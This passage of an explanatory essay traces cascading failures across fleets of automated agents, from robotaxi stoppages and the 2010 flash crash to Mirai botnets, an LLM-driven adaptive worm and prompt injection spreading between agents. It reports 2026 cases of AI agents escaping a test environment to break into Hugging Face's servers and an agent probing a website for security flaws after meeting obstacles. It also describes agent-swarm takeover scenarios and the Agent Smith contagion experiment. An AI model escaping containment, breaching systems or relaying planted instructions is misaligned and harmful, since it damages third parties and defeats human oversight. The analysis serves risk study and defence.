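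The police blamed a suspected system failure and said they were still investigating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. Lu's experience offers some support for this, because his car could still drive and pulled off the main carriageway once its emergency call system had responded. A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the lost connection as the established cause. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found in September that Apollo Go had still not published the cause or what it had changed. City officials had promised in April to publish their findings.

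If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, this would be a clear example of a shared flaw, since they all relied on the same central systems and responded to their failure in the same way. But a lost connection would not explain why only about a tenth of the fleet is known to have stopped. Perhaps many cars were parked or out of service that evening, or the fault affected only some of them. An attack can't be ruled out until somebody publishes the findings, but none of the official statements mentions one.

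Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. In late April, unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to new cities. Three national agencies had met officials from the cities with driverless cars and told local governments to review their own safety monitoring. The freeze also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had kept running normally. Shares in both fell by about 2%.

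San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was issuing permits again by late July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, four months after the stoppage, but only in outer districts with simpler roads. FintecDaily found that customers in one of these districts could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

### Why a safe stop is not safe for a fleet

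It makes sense to design a single car to stop when it loses its connection or can't interpret an intersection. A stationary car won't run anyone over, and it usually causes only a short delay. Engineers call this a minimum-risk strategy, but the risk is low only because of things outside the car, such as a free lane beside it, an operator with time to help and a tow truck nearby. When a hundred cars stop together, they all need these at once. The table above shows how quickly the free lanes run out. Six stopped cars per lane are about 23 times as likely to block a two-lane road as one per lane, because each additional car can line up with any car in the other lane. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) said the safe-stop mechanism in Wuhan may not have allowed for the effect of a large-scale failure on traffic.

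Both stoppages were well below the threshold at which Manhattan would split. But an ambulance depends on one particular route, and a single car in the wrong place can block it, even on an ordinary day. On 1 March 2026, a single Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KQED. A fleet stoppage makes such a blockage more likely. It also ties up the people who could move the car, which is why a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

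Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks so that one intrusion can reach only some of them. For an accidental loss of connection, a more direct remedy is to have cars leave the traffic lanes before they stop, as Zhu recommends. To do this, a car must be able to find a safe place without outside help. According to the commentary on 凤凰网, a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in final draft in June 2026, would require driverless cars to handle a failed connection or failed remote assistance on their own.

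An operator can also take cars off the road before trouble starts. Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm in the San Francisco area on 18 November 2026 and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One of its cars still blocked a flooded intersection, and the water disabled another. With fewer cars out, fewer could get stuck, but this only works for dangers that someone can foresee. The substation fire came without such warning, although nearly five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests.

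## The 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

Traders gave automated agents real power long before taxi companies did, and trading is better recorded than driving. An exchange stores every order with its time and account, so investigators can trace a disturbance from one trader to the next. In the flash crash of May 2010, a selling program that worked as its owner intended helped set off a fall across the US stock market. In August 2012, a malfunctioning program at Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders and nearly destroyed the firm, but the wider market stayed stable.

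### Thirteen minutes in May

The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. One contract was worth about $55,000 at the time.

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account at length. At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May, when prices were already unusually volatile and buyers scarce, an investment fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of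 the price or how quickly this completed the order.

A rule like this is normally cautious, because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. But volume includes every trade, and the same contract can change hands many times without reaching anyone who wants to keep it. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to c trades in the next minute, including the program's own sale. Those trades raise the program's next target by 0.09c contracts, so the first section's formula for an amplified reaction applies, with λ = 0.09c. If c is 5, trading settles at 1.8 times its original level. If c is 10, it settles at ten times that level, and if c is above about 11, it grows without limit. Actual volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. This loop alone could explain that only if c were almost 10, so other sellers probably contributed much of the increase.

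The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. According to the joint report, these firms began reducing their holdings at 2:41 p.m. and sold about 2,000 contracts in three minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini fell about 3% over those minutes. The firms then began trading contracts back and forth with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

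Under the 9% rule, 27,000 trades raise the program's target by roughly 2,400 contracts, twelve times as many as the fast traders had taken off the market. The program had little time to act on this increase. At 2:45:28 p.m., offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then halted trading in it for five seconds, under a rule meant to prevent a chain of further falls.

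When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and according to the joint report it sold the other 40,000 by about 2.51 p.m., while prices were rising.

### From futures to shares

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to shares. The E-mini and the SPY fund both follow the S&P 500, so when the E-mini became cheaper, arbitrageurs bought it and sold SPY or the underlying shares. Such trades support the E-mini's price but push share prices down. FOW reports that SPY also fell about 3%.

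In the second stage, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began to withdraw. According to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for American securities firms, many of these firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply. Fearing a wider problem, some firms then offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and others stopped trading altogether. Each pause was sensible for the individual firm, as stopping is for one confused taxi. But the firms had similar safeguards and the same prices triggered them, so buyers withdrew at the same time.

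Ordinary investors had standing instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price. The fall triggered these instructions when few buyers remained, and some shares sold for a cent to placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2.40 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. SIFMA estimates that about $1 trillion in market value had disappeared at the worst moment, although more than 98% of the shares traded changed hands within 10% of their earlier price. By 3.08 p.m. most prices had returned to normal.

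The five-second pause covered only the E-mini futures. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover, because the firms that had withdrawn from trading those shares took longer to return.

### Three suspects

The joint report described the crash as beginning with the large sell order. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not everyone in the industry was convinced. One reason for doubt is that the program's rule was to sell 9% of the volume, which left 91% to other sellers.

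Kirilenko and colleagues studied records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and concluded that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, did not cause it but made it worse. When few contracts remained on offer at the best price, the fast traders tended to take the last of them just before the price moved. This speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buyers sooner. It also makes trading more expensive for slower firms that make money by standing ready to buy and sell, and the researchers argue that these firms respond by keeping too little capacity to absorb a large order.

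They could not measure that last effect directly, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after they published their first results. Their agreement with the regulators about the large order is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the joint report based its account of the trigger partly on an early version of their paper.

A third suspect emerged in 2015, when American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. A spoofer places large orders that he intends to cancel, in this case to make other traders think many people wanted to sell. On 6 May 2010, Sarao's program kept large sell orders in the E-mini market for more than two hours. His guilty plea in 2016 established that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. By the authorities' own account, he switched the program off at about 2.40 p.m.,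 just before the steepest part of the fall.

Sarao, the fast traders and the fund company had all behaved in much the same way on days without a crash. Sarao spoofed on many other occasions, and the fast traders took the last contracts at the best price every day. The fund company had once sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, taking account of price and time as well as volume, without causing a crash. This suggests that none of the three was enough on its own. Whether a disturbance grew depended on the state of the market, just as a tap on the brake on the circular test track mattered only once enough cars were present. The market was already in a poor state before 2.32 p.m., and Sarao may have contributed to that.

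### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to software that the firm stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The code split a customer's order into many small ones, sent them to the market, and stopped when a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not check whether the old code still worked without it.

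In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent out its orders. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old code. A technician missed one server, and no colleague checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new type of order correctly. The eighth ran the old code, which had no working counter, so it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

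Before the market opened, an internal system sent the firm's staff 97 e-mails that named the old code, but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble began, staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old code as well and spread the fault from one server to all eight.

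In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million closing these positions. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case (SEC, 2013), the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the orders they send to the market.

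In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. But no chain of withdrawals followed, and the disturbance ended when Knight stopped sending orders.

### Why one error spread and the other did not

| | 6 May 2010 | 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
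| First disturbance | $4.1 billion sell order | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions |
| Was the program faulty? | No | Yes |
| Where it traded | One index future | 154 individual stocks |
| Duration | About 36 minutes, including the recovery | About 45 minutes |
| Effect on others | More than 300 securities traded at least 60% from their earlier price | 37 stocks moved more than 10% |

Knight's error was the larger of the two in dollars, but other traders responded to it differently. Knight's orders pushed prices away from what others thought the shares were worth, so they could profit by trading against Knight, which pushed prices back. Those traders probably gained much of the $460 million that Knight lost. Like drivers with a gain below one, they made the disturbance smaller. In 2010, the firms best placed to buy had little capacity left or did not trust the prices they saw, so they sold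 or withdrew, and the gain rose above one.

The comparison is not a fair test, though. Knight's buying and selling nearly balanced, so its net pressure on the market as a whole was only about $350 million, and its trades were spread over many stocks. The fund company's whole order was to sell, in the contract that other traders watch to judge the entire market. The market was also under strain on the day of that order.

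Better evidence comes from within the 2010 crash. The same program sold 35,000 contracts before the pause and 40,000 after it. Prices collapsed during the first batch and recovered during the second, although the second was larger and took less than half as long. Prices were lower by then, which attracts buyers, but the program had not slowed its selling, and it was the other traders who had changed their behavior.

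A competent test would have caught the fault in Knight's program, but testing the fund company's program would have revealed a problem only if the test included several thousand other traders reacting to it.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

The circuit breaker that paused the E-mini applied only to that product. American exchanges also had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The index fell by only about 9% at its lowest, so the breaker did not trigger.

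Regulators have since tightened the rules. Since 2013, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each stock can also trade only within a price band, which for most large companies is normally 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses the stock for five minutes. These rules make it nearly impossible for a large company's shares to trade at a penny during normal hours, as some did in 2010.

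A pause addresses firms' reactions to the original error, not the error itself. It gives firms time to check whether a price is real and lets buyers gather before the next trade. A clear limit also reduces the uncertainty that drives firms away, because they know in advance roughly where a sudden fall will stop and which trades will stand. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, in which everyone submits orders before anybody trades, so being a few milliseconds faster is worth much less. They prefer this to a tax on fast trading because they expect fast firms to pass the tax on to everyone else.

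In 2010, the E-mini had been falling for 13 minutes before the halt and began to recover within seconds of it. That timing is striking evidence for pauses, but it comes from one event, and a price that had dropped 5% for no good reason might have recovered anyway.

Later experience with trading pauses is mixed. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, most of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. A firm cannot easily price such a fund while some of its shares are not trading, so pauses in some securities can keep buyers away from others. Market participants disagreed about the pauses' role in that morning's trouble, so SEC staff examined them in a research note, reposted as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide breaker halted trading on four days. Trading resumed in an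 orderly way each time, but on three of those days the index ended lower than when the halt began. Investors had a real reason to sell, and a pause can only remove the part of a fall that comes from traders reacting to one another, so these further falls were not a failure of the rule.

A badly set circuit breaker can make a sell-off worse. China introduced one on 4 January 2016 that halted trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after 7%. The two limits were so close together that investors who returned from the first halt rushed to sell before the second. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it had been open for less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

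Price limits also do not stop a program that trades far too much at ordinary prices. Knight, for example, had its own rule against orders more than 9.5% away from the market price, but that rule did not restrict how much the firm traded. Stopping such a program requires a limit on the orders each firm sends, which falls under the rules on brokers.

A circuit breaker can stop a failure before anyone knows its cause. The exchange stopped the E-mini's fall without knowing what had caused it, whereas regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, which people have argued about since. Knight's staff instead tried to find the fault before disconnecting the system, which cost the firm about $10 million a minute.

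### AI agents as traders

Trading programs in 2010 followed fixed rules that people had written. In 2024, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee and a former investment banker, warned that a neural network that develops its own trading strategies might learn that it can profit by making a shock worse (Reuters, 2024). The 2010 sell program made the crash worse through a feedback loop that its owner had presumably overlooked, whereas a program like the one Hall described would make a shock worse because doing so was profitable.

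In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's tone had changed by April 2026, when it told parliament that it was testing whether AI agents might herd, all buying or selling together, and so amplify a sell-off (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

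Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their goals drift from the ones their owners set. She suggested that markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. Seers (2026) described the speech as a possible shift in the Bank's position, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

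Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech that the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The concern about collusion has some experimental support. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, simulated traders that learn by trial and error and found that these traders could earn cartel profits without communicating. In one version, each program holds back while prices look normal and trades aggressively after an unusual move. If real agents learned this strategy, an accidental shock could make them all trade aggressively at once.

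Two weeks after Hall's speech, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's committee was considering agents at different institutions that respond to similar information. Another worry is a flaw in a popular model. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* gives the example of many firms mispricing loans because their models share a weakness that leads them to misjudge the same risks.

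None of these warnings describes a crash that AI agents have caused. Breeden cites a review by market practitioners suggesting that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she expects this could change quickly. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

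People also herd without AI. The November report describes hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to make similar trades in government bonds. When some cut their positions, they seem to have helped push up French borrowing costs, although little of the disturbance reached other markets. If AI agents make herding worse, they will probably do so by making more traders react alike and leaving less time for anyone to step in. Existing circuit breakers already deal with the lack of time when prices jump within seconds. They are less useful against agents that all sell steadily for a week, because prices may never fall far enough in one day to reach a limit.

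## Mirai and later botnets: insecure devices turned on others

Knight Capital lost money from its own faulty program, so it had a strong reason to prevent the failure. The owner of a badly protected security camera has less reason to care, because the camera can be used to attack strangers while it keeps filming. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of such devices and turned them into a botnet, a group of compromised machines that somebody controls remotely.

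Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked Mirai for seven months, partly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai searched for new devices to infect almost at random, so infected devices kept contacting these addresses and the researchers could count them. Most of the devices they could identify were security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. Many manufacturers shipped products with a standard password that owners never changed, so Mirai could get in by trying a list of 62 common logins.

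The devices came from dozens of manufacturers and ran on several kinds of chip. This variety gave little protection, because very different machines can share a simple flaw, such as a guessable password.

### How the botnet grew

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. It had infected 834 devices after one minute, about 11,000 after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. In September the number of infected devices fluctuated between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

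Epidemiologists call the branching ratio the reproduction number, R. An outbreak grows while R is above one. R falls when few vulnerable devices remain or when people clean infected devices sooner.

Antonakakis and colleagues report that the number of infected devices initially doubled every 75 minutes. To calculate the reproduction number R from this doubling time T, we also need D, the average time a device stays infected. If an infected device infects others at a steady rate, then R = 1 + D × (ln 2)/T. The outbreak stops growing once a share 1 − 1/R of the vulnerable devices are repaired, because each infected device then infects no more than one other on average.

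| Average time a device stays infected | R at a 75-minute doubling time | Share of vulnerable devices to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.6 | 36% |
| 6 hours | 4.3 | 77% |
| 24 hours | 14.3 | 93% |

If people clean their devices within an hour of infection, the outbreak ends even though most of the vulnerable devices are still unrepaired. But if infections last a day, leaving a tenth of those devices unrepaired is enough to keep the outbreak growing, so the population starts to behave like a weakest-link system.

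These values apply only to the first few hours. At a constant 75-minute doubling time, Mirai would have grown from 11,000 to 64,500 devices in a little over three hours, but it took nearly twenty. At that slower average pace, R would be about 3 if infections lasted a day. The researchers' possible explanations for Mirai's modest speed include the devices' weak hardware and a bottleneck in the central system that installed the program.

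Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could soon infect it again. A lasting decline in infections required repairs or blocking.

The November peak came from a new version of Mirai that exploited a flaw in home routers. It caused an outage at the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom, which quickly updated its customers' routers remotely. Infections fell soon afterwards.

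The later decline was concentrated in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia lost 98.5% of its infected devices, and it and two other companies accounted for 30% of the worldwide decline. The researchers think some network companies probably took action. Such companies are in a good position to help because a hundred networks contained 79% of the infected devices in September, and a hundred companies are much easier to reach than hundreds of thousands of households.

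### Who paid for the attacks

Mirai's operators used it mainly for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it can no longer serve its real visitors. On 18 September 2016 they began attacking OVH, a French company that hosts websites. Three days later they attacked the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, Krebs on Security, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. That was 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* puts the September attacks at nearly 1 terabit per second but does not give separate figures for the two targets.

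On 21 October, an attack on the American company Dyn disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the attacker had also targeted PlayStation servers and other gaming services, and concluded that games were the likely target. If so, neither Dyn nor the people who couldn't reach PayPal were the intended victims. About 71% of the attacking addresses in a sample matched known Mirai devices, so other machines may also have taken part.

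Over five months the researchers counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. Half the targets were in the United States, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices. An American law on device security would have had little direct effect on those devices.

The harm to each owner was probably small. If all 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices took part in the attack on Krebs, each sent two to three megabits per second, roughly the traffic of a video call. An owner might have noticed a slower connection, but the camera or router still worked. Most of these devices had no screen to show a warning, and manufacturers had no established way to contact buyers.

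Even a well-informed owner had little reason to act. Repairing one camera would have weakened the attack on Krebs by less than one part in 200,000. In Varian's model, a participant who gains almost nothing from a safer system makes no effort, and nearly every owner of a vulnerable device was in that position. Manufacturers had already been paid. The targets, their users and the companies that defended them bore most of the cost.

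A botnet can overwhelm its target only when the number of devices passes a threshold. One camera sending 2.5 megabits per second is harmless, but about 4,000 of them can fill a 10-gigabit connection. A single attacker becomes dangerous by recruiting thousands of these devices without their owners' cooperation.

### Appliances and the electricity grid

A botnet could also do harm through the electricity its devices use. A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers are using at any moment, because it can store very little. If demand suddenly rises, the generators slow down. If they slow too much, protective equipment disconnects them, which makes the shortage worse.

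In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker taking control of many internet-connected air conditioners or water heaters and switching them on together. Operators design grids to keep working after any single component fails, but they plan supply on the assumption that customers will use power much as they have in the past.

In a small model of a grid in the western United States, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. The researchers calculated that this rise would take 90,000 air conditioners. At one kilowatt each, they would draw 90 megawatts, so the model's total demand was only about 300 megawatts. Winter demand in the United States peaks at about 500,000 megawatts, and raising that by 30% would take 150 million air conditioners.

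The result for Poland is harder to dismiss. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand overloaded some power lines. As those lines failed, their current moved to others, and the cascade took out 263 lines and cut off 86% of demand. Causing that 1% rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners, roughly a third of the number of devices Mirai had at its peak.

Huang and colleagues questioned the scale of the danger in a 2019 paper whose title begins "Not everything is dark and gloomy". They simulated a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points and modeled its protective equipment in more detail. Attacks could split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers in a controlled way, but its protections prevented a general blackout in a wide range of attacks. Disconnecting some customers early is much like using a circuit breaker in a market.

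An attacker might also profit without causing a blackout. Soltan and colleagues found that a 5% rise in peak demand could raise the cost of generating electricity by 20%, since operators have to buy from expensive reserve plants. Shekari (2020) examined how a botnet of appliances could manipulate electricity markets in *IoT Skimmer*. The owners of the compromised appliances would share the cost of this manipulation with every other customer.

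### Why takedowns rarely last

Arresting one botnet operator leaves the devices insecure, so others can still use them. Somebody published Mirai's code on 30 September 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of control servers. The operators of these groups competed for the same devices and sometimes attacked one another's servers. Other versions of Mirai were still active when police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack in February 2017.

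Later botnets have been much larger. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, estimated in 2025 that a botnet called Aisuru controlled between one and four million machines. Cloudflare measured one Aisuru attack at 29.7 terabits per second, almost 48 times as large as the one on Krebs. In August 2025 American authorities took control of a competing botnet, Rapper Bot, and its attacks stopped. But the devices it had infected were still vulnerable, and Krebs reported that Aisuru and other botnets soon took over many of them. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted the servers behind Aisuru and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices.

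A takedown like this can end an attack within hours, which matters a great deal to the target. But it does not lower the reproduction number of the next botnet, and it may leave more devices for that botnet to infect.

Some newer botnet operators prefer computers more powerful than cameras. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes one botnet that used other people's servers to mine cryptocurrency. Another, NadMesh, was still at an early stage in July 2026. According to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, it gives servers running AI software the highest priority. It also sets up several independent ways to stay on a machine, so removing one leaves the machine infected.

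### A worm that adapts to its victims

Older worms carry fixed instructions and can infect only machines with the flaws they were written to exploit. In June 2026 researchers presented a prototype worm that uses a language model to decide how to attack each machine. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that the researchers used a freely available model and kept the worm inside an isolated virtual network.

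That network contained servers, desktop computers and small household devices. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the researchers' own summary, explains that the model can run on a single graphics processor, the type of chip most AI software needs. The worm looks for infected machines that have one and runs the model on them. The other infected machines send their requests to these. The worm therefore doesn't need an outside AI company, which could notice the activity and close the account.

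Variety among machines may offer less protection against such a worm. If 5% of machines have a certain flaw, a traditional worm that exploits it can spread only among that 5%. A worm that can find a different flaw in each kind of machine has more potential victims, which raises its reproduction number. But reasoning about each victim takes time and computing power, so each infection may be slower. The prototype shows that this kind of spread is possible, but it was tested on an isolated network, so we can't infer from it how fast such a worm would spread on the internet, where machines differ more and defenders respond.

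David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in the study, called it a "wake-up call". Lie also told Mogensen that AI can help defenders fix the same weaknesses.

### An agent that borrows other people's AI

Symantec, a security company, found a related design in the summer of 2026, when an attacker sent the full instructions for an autonomous agent to a decoy that Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI server. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The exposed server was meant to do the planning, while the agent's other tools attacked further machines.

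The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec learned what the attacker had designed but not how well it worked or how many machines it infected. Symantec found none of the individual techniques new but was concerned that an attacker with little skill could give the agent a goal and leave the rest to it.

In *Bring Your Own Agent*, Zenity Labs describes three other operators who tried to use its decoy AI servers for offensive work between March and May 2026. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most of these were searches for exposed servers and attempts to use stolen access keys, according to Markovic (2026) in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

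The owner of a hijacked AI server has a stronger incentive to act than the owner of a hijacked camera. Every request to a model uses processing time or costs money, so the owner may get an unexpected bill, which could lead them to regain control of the server sooner. But the owner doesn't bear the losses of the people whose machines the agent attacks.

### Could agents take over the internet?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes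 his forecast of a "persistent botnet" within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Many security experts objected, and some argued that the July incident was weaker evidence than it appeared. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, with their safety filters switched off. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, that the test environment's security had been "extremely lax" and that the agents did what their training rewarded. This is a good argument against concluding that the agents had a secret ambition, but it is less reassuring for Hugging Face because they still entered its servers.

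The main technical objection is that a swarm of AI agents needs models and the hardware to run them, whereas a traditional botnet costs little to run once it has infected its devices. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". AI companies can cut off attackers who use their models, and attackers who run open models have to pay for computing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly told Ortutay that the most capable models need huge data centres and that few places in the world could host a copy.

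The June worm only partly answers this objection. It ran on its victims' hardware, so its operator would not have to pay for computing. However, a model that fits on one graphics processor is less capable than the models that need a data centre. The danger depends on how well models that run on ordinary machines can hack, and that is likely to increase as small models improve. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from new technology, also suggested that an agent could rent computing from a company that did not know what it was hosting.

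Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet's networks and technologies differ too much for a single takeover to be practical. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a worldwide impact. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company had already grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, with no attacker involved.

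A swarm could do serious damage long before it controlled most of the network, so the danger is probably harder to reject than Amodei's forecast about "the entire internet". Mirai never controlled more than a tiny fraction of the world's connected devices, and it still cut many people off from major websites. But the evidence so far doesn't support Amodei's timetable, because nobody has shown an AI-driven botnet growing quickly outside a laboratory.

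Many incidents came to light later in the autumn, but most were simple. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have entered their systems during tests. In another case, an agent looking for old Canadian divorce records ran into obstacles and began checking the website for security flaws. Jack Cable, who helped investigate several of these cases, called the hacks "quite rudimentary" and said they mostly used kinds of flaws that defenders have understood for decades.

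Guessable passwords were already a well-known problem when Mirai appeared, but the devices stayed vulnerable because the people who could fix them had little reason to. Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to install fixes, while an AI agent can keep searching for systems that haven't installed them.

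## Planted instructions that spread between language-model agents

A botnet grows by exploiting weak passwords and software flaws. Attackers can also redirect a language-model agent with ordinary text. The model receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any e-mail or web page it opens as one stream of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, but the model has only learned to give some parts priority, and nothing forces it to. It may therefore follow a sentence in an e-mail that looks like a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an AI for help and the AI opens a website where an attacker has planted instructions.

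In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reported OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Still, models have become much more resistant to it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against an automated attacker and described it as the company's most resistant model at the time. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of the automated attacker's direct attacks on Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in material the agent was processing.

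A planted instruction becomes contagious if it also asks the agent to pass it on. Each agent that obeys sends the text to others, and some of those obey too. The attacker doesn't have to break into any machine, as the AI-driven worm of June 2026 did, because the agents use permissions that their owners gave them. (Agents can also pick up misconduct from one another when nobody has planted anything.)

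### One image in a million albums

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that chatted in pairs. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that handles text and images, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, half the agents each chose an image from their album and sent it with a question to a partner, which saved the image and answered. The researchers altered one image so that an agent with it in its album would nearly always choose it and then produce a harmful sentence they had selected in advance.

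With 256 agents and the image in one album, 81% to 91% of agents produced the sentence in round 16, and about 98% or more did in round 24. An attacker who compromised one new agent per round would have reached only an eighth of the agents after 32 rounds.

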